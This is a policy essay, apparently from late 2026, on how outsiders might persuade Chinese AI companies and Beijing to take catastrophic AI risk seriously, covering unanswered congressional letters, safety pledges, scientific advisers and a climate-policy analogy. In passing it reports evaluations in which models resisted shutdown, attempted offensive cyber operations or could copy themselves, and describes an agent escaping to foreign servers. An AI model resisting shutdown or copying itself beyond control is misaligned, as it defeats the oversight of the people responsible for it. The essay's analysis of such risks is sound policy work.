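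Suppose the letter had gone the other way, and a member of China's legislature had accused Anthropic of serving American intelligence, then asked how it tests its models and whether it would admit inspectors. Anthropic would probably not have answered, although its chief executive talks about catastrophic risk more than almost anyone in the industry.

Suppose 3% of worried Chinese executives would have answered Khanna, compared with 1% of unworried ones. If we start with a 50% chance that an executive is worried, not getting an answer lowers it to 49.5%.

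The three companies aren't a representative sample either. Khanna did not write to Zhipu, which was probably the most likely to respond because its chief executive has signed public warnings. Writing to Zhipu would have been awkward, though. It has been on an American export blacklist since January 2025, and the House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to its links with the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

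Khanna drew a different conclusion from the silence. He told the companies that each refusal would "strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty between our governments". He seems to think that the companies need binding rules, that they won't bind themselves, and that only governments can impose such rules.

This conclusion holds whatever the reason for the executives' silence, because a government can bind companies whether their executives are afraid to speak, unconvinced or waiting for stronger models. But the companies' failure to reply adds little to the case for a treaty. Khanna would still have wanted one if all three companies had accepted, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. American companies' promises have the same weakness. Even if a treaty is necessary, it may not be achievable. If the companies ignored Khanna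 because Beijing opposes a slowdown, Beijing is also less likely to sign a treaty.

### Requests that companies accepted

Chinese companies have agreed to other safety requests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

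As written, Zhipu's promise to stop is close to what Khanna wanted from its competitors two years later. Zhipu made the promise even though China's government did not sign the ministers' statement from the same summit, which is some evidence that a Chinese company could then go further than its government. But Zhipu and some other signatories missed the Paris deadline, and the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Zhipu in June 2026. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu has kept its promise.

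The second agreement was domestic. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the industry ministry's research academy CAICT, published a set of AI safety commitments with 17 initial signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety.

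| Request | Who made it | Main demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Publish thresholds, and stop if risks exceed them | Zhipu signed but missed the deadline |
| Domestic pledge, December 2024 | Chinese industry alliance | Test models, set up safety teams and be more open | 17 companies signed at first |
| Khanna's first request, September 2026 | Member of the US Congress | Join American laboratories in slowing down | None of the three companies answered in time |
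| Khanna's second letter, 28 September 2026 | The same member | Disclose plans and tests, and consider inspections | No public answer |

At least two of the companies that ignored Khanna (DeepSeek and Alibaba) had already promised a Chinese body that they would test their models. Khanna's demands were much harder to meet, so the comparison doesn't show that the companies responded differently because of who was asking. A better test would be for the alliance to ask its members to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. If they accepted, we would know that companies can agree to slow down when a Chinese body asks them to.

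There is some evidence that companies have kept the domestic pledge, but most of it came late. DeepSeek reportedly tested for frontier risks without publishing the results, and did not publish its risk policy until almost two years after signing. Tencent took nearly as long to publish a system card. These steps also followed a year of serious incidents abroad and growing official attention at home, so it is hard to give the pledge much credit for them.

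### Convergence and its limits

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in January 2025 that the domestic pledge showed Chinese and Western companies converging on AI safety. Companies in both countries have promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, give staff responsibility for safety and tell the public more. If they run similar tests, they can compare methods and results even while their governments are at odds.

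The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and the Party's language, objects that the Party's goals limit what Chinese companies can promise. Because *anquan* also covers political content, a promise to hire a safety team may mean hiring more people to check what a chatbot says about the Party. A company also can't credibly promise to put safety ahead of a national goal, because it doesn't decide which goals come first.

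The wording of the pledges partly supports each side. The Party has no reason to object when a company tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and the domestic pledge resembles the Seoul text on testing. But the domestic pledge has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks are too high. Such a promise could conflict with a national strategy of rapid development, so its omission fits the China Media Project's argument.

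The main counterexample is Zhipu, which signed the safety commitments in Seoul, but this is weak evidence while its thresholds remain unpublished. The evidence so far supports Carnegie's view that the two countries' companies are converging on testing, as well as the China Media Project's doubt that they are converging on a willingness to stop if a model proves too dangerous.

### How to approach executives under each reading

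If executives are worried but constrained, public demands are likely to backfire, because meeting them would look like obeying a foreign politician. Quiet technical help is more promising. Foreign researchers could publish tests that any laboratory can run, translate them into Chinese and answer engineers' questions. A Chinese evaluator could then do the hands-on work, as Concordia AI did for DeepSeek.

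A domestic sponsor would help too. The industry alliance could ask every major company to adopt the same test, so that none lost ground to its Chinese rivals by being careful. The alliance's backing would also give executives a Chinese proposal to support. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has shown that an executive can speak about AI safety without endorsing an American plan. According to Thorbecke, he said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world".

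Outsiders may never learn whether quiet help worked. That is tolerable if the aim is to make Chinese models safer, but it is a serious problem if America plans to slow down in return, because America would need to see what the companies had changed.

Persuading an unconcerned executive requires evidence, preferably about the company's own models. In August Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary evaluation in which the American and British governments' testing bodies found that the guardrails on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By November Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced cyber capabilities. The evaluation may have influenced the company, but so may the threat of American sanctions.

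Chinese tests may be more persuasive still, because executives can't dismiss them as American marketing. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of loss of control were already appearing and could be measured. Washington has meanwhile made its own evidence harder to use. Khanna cites public reports that CAISI, the American testing body, was blocked from publishing its assessments of models, and executives are unlikely to be persuaded by assessments they can't read.

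If executives accept the danger but have other priorities, customers could give them a commercial reason to act by insisting on a safety report before adopting a model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that their developers have begun to make money from them. Paying customers therefore have some influence, though people who download the weights for free have little. If the United States banned Chinese models, as Washington was reportedly considering in the summer, it would give up that influence.

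The most useful request to make of executives who think AI is not yet dangerous is that they agree to a capability threshold and a fixed response if a model crosses it. A company might promise, for instance, not to release a model's weights if the model resists being shut down in more than 10% of tests. Executives who expect dangerous models to be years away should find such promises easy to make today.

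Some thresholds would have consequences sooner than those executives expect. DeepSeek's V4 Pro would already have failed this threshold in Concordia AI's shutdown tests, at 12% with added guardrails and 40% without them. The 40% figure is more relevant for an open-weight model because users can run it without the guardrails.

Companies would also have to set thresholds low enough to leave time to respond. If a single upgrade raised a model's success rate at copying itself from 10% to 60%, a threshold of 50% would give no warning. As a valuable new model approached the threshold, its developer would be tempted to redefine the test. Publishing the test in advance and having an outside evaluator run it would make any change harder to hide. Eric Xu's advice to speed up until the risks become perceptible would be less reckless if Huawei first said how it would respond to them.

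### The risk of helping a rival

American hawks object that helping Chinese companies with safety could make Chinese AI stronger. The standard example is training with human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions. It later helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, so its members could reasonably see technical advice as another transfer of American capabilities. Even sharing tests carries some risk, because a laboratory can use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better.

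The best reply is that a Chinese AI system that escaped control could harm Americans too. And some kinds of help, such as advice on isolating a test environment, keeping logs or reporting an incident, do little to make a model more capable.

Suppose American advice lowered the chance that a Chinese laboratory causes a disaster from 4% to 3%, but also sped the laboratory up by a week, which is about 8% of the 93-day American lead that Raschka measured. The advice would be worth giving unless losing that week raised other risks by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks a slightly smaller lead is very dangerous could still oppose giving the advice, but would have to explain why a week matters so much.

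The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1962 an American official publicly described permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks. In the 1990s Washington declined to help China with the same technology. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) argues that rivals can share safety technology more easily when the basic idea is enough, and that sharing becomes riskier when the recipient needs detailed help that could expose secrets.

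Much of the useful advice on AI safety is easier to share. A Chinese engineer can learn from a published paper how to isolate a test environment. Helping to get a monitoring system working on a particular model is harder, because an American company would need close access to the model and may have to reveal how similar American systems work. American companies should leave most of that work to Chinese evaluators.

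## What persuading the Party-state would take

If outsiders persuade one Chinese AI company to be careful, its competitors can carry on unchanged, but the Party-state can bind all of them at once. Suppose a slowdown works only if all six leading companies accept it, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all six agree is about 1.6%, so an outsider with even a 2% chance of persuading the Party-state should start there. This reasoning doesn't apply to measures that help even when a single company adopts them, such as isolating a test environment.

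Chinese companies also react quickly to new rules. A new regulation on companion chatbots aims to prevent conversations that lead users to harm themselves. Samm Sacks (2026), a researcher at the think tank New America who visited China in the summer, wrote in the Financial Times that many technology companies told her they were worried about complying. Some went further than the rule required and removed their AI agents from app stores.

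The government could also make catastrophic risk a safer subject for executives by discussing it more often itself. That could end the silence whatever its cause. But executives who aren't concerned would repeat the official language too, so outsiders would learn little about what any of them really think.

### The case against lobbying Beijing

Foreigners have little influence over how China makes rules. Sacks says Chinese regulation often follows incidents inside the country, because the Party needs to look responsive to keep its authority. Taxi drivers in Wuhan got the leadership's attention by protesting against Baidu's driverless taxis, a kind of pressure that a foreign think tank can't apply. Since 2017, Chinese law has also required most foreign nonprofits that want an office in China to find an official sponsor and register with the police.

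American policy has made contact harder too. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which hosts some of China's main discussions of AI safety, on an export blacklist. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact but is sure to discourage it.

Foreign pressure can also discredit the idea it is meant to promote. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Global Times treated their safety concerns as cover for protecting their market position. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's CISS, Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. But she argues that when people use the same words to describe a risk and to justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell which purpose they have.

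Foreign money carries a similar danger. If an American foundation suddenly paid for dozens of Chinese safety institutes, the Ministry of State Security might see it as an attempt to hold back a strategic industry. Chinese scientists who had been warning about AI for years could then come under suspicion.

Some officials may also think they could already deal with a runaway system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might shut the system down, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. This confidence has some basis, since the government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there in 2009.

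But pulling the plug works only on machines the government controls. It would not stop an agent that had copied itself to servers abroad, or a model whose weights foreigners had already downloaded. A blackout would also become more expensive as China approached its target of 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. These arguments should interest Chinese officials more than American forecasts of superintelligence, because they concern the limits of the Party's power.

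Even if the Party-state were persuaded to fear AI, it might respond by tightening political control without reducing catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that took effect in November 2025. They require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and to cover 31 main risks, of which violations of "core socialist values" come first.

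China Media Project also asked three approved Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu recommended none and gave stock statements about the government's support for ethnic cultures. A model could pass every test of political content and still rewrite its own shutdown script. Outsiders who urge Beijing to "take AI safety seriously" may therefore prompt more censorship. A narrower request, such as one to test whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves, would be harder to misinterpret.

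### Four combinations of concern

The best approach depends on whether the companies, the state, both or neither worry about catastrophic risk. In the table, a state that worries only about politically harmful output counts as unconcerned.

| Companies | Party-state | Whom to approach | With what | What the companies' silence would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Worried | The government first, then company engineers | A mutual agreement that each side can check | Executives repeat official warnings but leave proposals to officials |
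| Worried | Unconcerned | Scientists and advisers whom officials trust | Evidence for the advisers, and quiet technical help for the companies | Public silence, with unpublished tests and some frankness in private |
| Unconcerned | Worried | Regulators and standards bodies | Tests, thresholds and ways to enforce them | Executives say little even after officials have spoken, and do the minimum to comply |
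| Unconcerned | Unconcerned | Scientists | Demonstrations on Chinese models, and help against misuse | Silence in private as well as in public, with little voluntary testing |

The second combination calls for the most discretion. If a foreigner told an unconcerned government that its executives were privately frightened, the executives might suffer for it. Foreigners should pass on the evidence that worries the executives without naming them.

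The record up to December 2026 is closest to the third combination. Officials have published warnings about loss of control, while Liang Wenfeng apparently did not raise the subject even with his investors. But the fit is loose, because the state's concern is uneven and some executives probably think "not yet". The right approach could therefore change within a year or two.

### How scientists' ideas reach the leadership

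Scientists and academics are the most promising route to persuading the Party-state. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) explains that technology executives often dominate American debates about AI policy, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when drafting policy.

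The history of one phrase shows how this might work. In September 2021 an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, a professor of technology policy at Tsinghua, published ethical norms for the science ministry. One was to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and again in Shanghai in July 2026.

Sheehan sees this as a principle moving from one ministry's non-binding guidance to the top of the Party. It suggests the scientists had influence, but Party leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, apparently with national control of the technology in mind. Xi may have adopted the phrase because it suited both purposes.

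### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The clearest case of scientists and advisers getting an organization set up is the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They give much of the credit to four people: Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

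Foreign statements and summits helped them at several points:

1. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction risk as Amodei, Altman and Hassabis.
2. In November 2023 Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, despite objections. China signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes.
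3. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, in response to comments by the American-based physicist Max Tegmark.
4. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute, and some of them set up websites.
5. In February 2025 the association made its debut at the Paris summit. It brought existing institutions together, so the government did not have to choose a winner.

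Foreigners helped mainly by creating a club that influential Chinese people wanted to join. The Chinese advisers then worked out what kind of institution their own government would accept. This is a more hopeful precedent than Ro Khanna's letters, but it is weak evidence that the leadership fears catastrophe, because Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

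The association has little authority. It had no dedicated staff or budget when it started, whereas Britain's institute began with more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. A follow-up by the same researchers in AI Frontiers later in 2025 also found no dedicated staff or budget. The association did not have a website in Chinese. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name.

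Fu has said the association has government support, and an official from the main economic planning agency has confirmed this. Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute that Xue leads, lists the association's work as researching safety evaluation, promoting standards and representing China abroad. None of this gives the association power over companies. In July 2025 it presented a slightly expanded version of the industry's 2024 safety commitments, and DeepSeek, which had signed the original, did not sign the new version.

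For foreigners, the association is therefore mostly useful for meeting people who advise the government. Whether those people can change policy depends on their own standing, which the association's launch probably improved.

### What the advisers want

Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance, has given some of the starkest warnings. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter that year calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

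Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, signed the pause letter too, but he later emphasised defence more. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he argued in 2025 that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, although BAAI does relatively little safety research. He has consistently expected human-level AI in about 2045, which may make a slowdown now seem less urgent to him.

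Huang also co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence with Gao Wen, the government adviser who said in December 2026 that "development is paramount". Sheehan reports that the paper described how an AI system could repeatedly improve itself, with inevitably catastrophic results unless sufficient countermeasures were taken. Gao therefore knew the argument for catastrophic risk years before he rejected a slowdown, so explaining it to him again would probably achieve little.

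Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. Taken literally, the law would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind. But nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so a developer could always claim to be complying. Zhou's views carry more weight than the slogan alone would give them, because his laboratory does some of China's best testing for dangerous capabilities.

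Fu Ying is mainly concerned with diplomacy. In a February 2025 article she urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find, though she accepted that they may be easier to misuse. She called for cooperation on catastrophic risk again at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her defence of open models suits Chinese companies commercially, so officials can accept much of what she says without giving anything up.

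### Why professors speak and executives do not

The advisers' openness is further evidence that catastrophe is not a forbidden subject in China. Zeng and Huang signed a foreign call for a pause and still held prominent posts afterwards. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that intellectuals have considerable leeway until the leadership settles on a position, after which prudent people avoid contradicting it. Beijing attacked Amodei's plan in September 2026, so intellectuals may now have less freedom to support a slowdown than in 2023.

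Running a company could still constrain what executives say about catastrophic risk. A professor who warns of extinction has no investors or regulators to alarm, and may gain a reputation for foresight. But the executives may just be less worried, and comparing them with professors can't show which explanation is right.

Zhipu offers weak evidence that academic contacts can make executives more willing to discuss AI risk. The company answers to the same regulators as other Chinese companies and also needs investors, yet two of its leaders, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, have spoken about the subject. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, where Yao, Xue and Fu are based. Its leaders may have become worried through their academic contacts, or learned from them how to discuss the subject safely. Either way, a Chinese professor who talked to the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot might have more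 effect than another letter from abroad.

### How China came to take climate change seriously

Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that China's leaders could come to take AI risks seriously as they did climate change, once they saw a threat to China itself. The change he describes had roughly three stages:

1. **Resistance.** China helped found the UN's scientific panel on climate change in 1988, but for years it opposed binding limits on its emissions. Demand for electricity at peak times often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and leaders feared that limits would slow growth. Some commentators called climate policy a Western "low-carbon conspiracy".
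2. **A Chinese assessment.** Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China. Their report, published in 2006, found that it was already threatening ecosystems and food security.
3. **An industrial interest.** China wanted to rely less on imported oil and gas, and in 2011 it made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan. Talk of a conspiracy then stopped, possibly with help from censors.

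Chan concludes that AI safety has to become a domestic priority rather than remain a foreign demand. He adds that Chinese leaders don't need to believe superintelligence is near before acting, since they could start by addressing cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway agents.

The second stage is the easiest to imitate. A Chinese study could examine what an escaped agent might do to the country's power grids, hospitals and banks. Foreigners could not commission it, but they could publish tests and incident reports for the Chinese researchers to use. The economic planning agency would be a valuable participant because it also promotes AI adoption.

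However, China changed its position on climate slowly and incompletely. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao still argued that rich countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries had to prioritize growth. In 2009 China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output to 40 to 45% below the 2005 level by 2020. That target allowed total emissions to rise as the economy grew, and Chinese negotiators at the Copenhagen summit resisted international verification.

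China's annual emissions grew from about 7 billion tonnes in 2007 to about 12 billion in 2023. A government can evidently accept that a danger is real and still add to it for years. Zhou's 45-degree rule could work like China's climate target, by letting AI become ever more capable as long as safety appeared to keep pace.

*An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding and Seligsohn 2026) gives a different reason for caution about foreign warnings. When Al Gore presented his climate slides to 300 people in Beijing in 2010, almost everyone who asked a question wanted to know the solution, and Gore offered little beyond vague references to wind and solar power. Chinese officials who hear an American warning about AI may ask the same thing, and no one can yet sell them a product that reduces AI risk the way cheap solar panels reduce emissions.

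Ding and Seligsohn also note that China has avoided the role of climate leader while installing more wind and solar power each year than the rest of the world combined. Its speeches would have led observers to underestimate how much it would build. Official reticence about AI risk therefore does not rule out serious action, though China had strong economic reasons to act on climate.

The comparison with AI is weaker in three respects:

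- **Local harm.** People in Chinese cities could see floods and smog, and much of the smog came from the same coal that warmed the climate. Runaway AI has not yet caused a disaster in China. If regulation follows domestic incidents, as Sacks suggests, it may take one to change policy.
- **Commercial gain.** Chinese companies could sell solar panels, batteries and electric cars. They might also sell testing services and secure agents, but they can't sell a decision to leave a more powerful model unbuilt.
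- **Rivalry.** If America kept burning coal while China cut back, China did not have to fear permanent military inferiority. Leaders in both countries fear that the side that slows down on AI will fall behind the other.

The climate precedent therefore gives more reason to hope for safety testing and technical standards, which can support a growing industry, than for a slowdown. Its timing is also discouraging, because the assessment, planning and change in official attitudes took roughly a decade, far longer than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

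### Whether official concern is sincere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, is relatively hopeful about Beijing. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), written in April and updated in October, argues that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

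MIRI's evidence includes a January 2025 speech at Davos in which Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition over AI a potential "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's UN ambassador said that humanity must keep the ability to press the stop button. MIRI also cites the official safety framework of September 2026, which discusses AI that improves itself.

Sceptics can interpret most of the same record differently:

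| Evidence | Promising reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| China signed the Bletchley Declaration | Beijing accepts that advanced AI could cause catastrophe | The declaration required nothing new, and Beijing feared exclusion from later talks |
| Officials call for global rules through the UN | China wants to coordinate | China has long preferred to work through the UN |
| China has its own safety association | The state is preparing to manage frontier risks | The association had no dedicated staff or budget and has no power over companies |
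| Xi wants AI under human control | He fears runaway systems | He wants AI to obey the Party |
| Prominent scientists warn of extinction | The government's advisers are worried | Security and economic agencies have much more authority |

MIRI's list of statements is weaker evidence of sincerity than its length suggests. Suppose a sincerely worried government would call for human control of AI 90% of the time, and an insincere one 70% of the time. Hearing the call would raise a 50% estimate of sincerity only to 56%. Hearing it from more officials would add little, because they take their wording from the leadership. Many of the statements were also meant for foreign audiences. The October update does not weigh them against Beijing's September attack on Amodei's plan.

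Some of the best evidence of sincerity comes from documents written for domestic use. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI safety. The decision listed this alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster prevention. Sheehan is confident that the passage does not refer to chatbots' political content, which the document covers elsewhere. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, held a study session on AI. Singer and colleagues report that the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

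The scientists' warnings are also hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners, meant to lull Americans into slowing down. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Huang, Zhou and others often spoke in Chinese to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad.

The domestic record makes it likely that some leaders and advisers are sincerely worried about large-scale harm from AI, but it does not show that they would accept slower growth to prevent it. Sacks thinks Americans too often excuse blocking safeguards at home by claiming that China cares only about protecting the Party. Her argument is sound for safeguards that would benefit America whatever China does, but a mutual slowdown would require more evidence of China's intentions.

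Beijing could give the association a budget, its own staff and the power to delay a dangerous model. It could also extend its pre-release checks to the unreleased models that companies use to build stronger ones. Either step would be a costly signal because it would slow Chinese companies down. Americans would still want to see the checks working, and Dong accepts that safety pledges without outside verification do little to reassure Washington.
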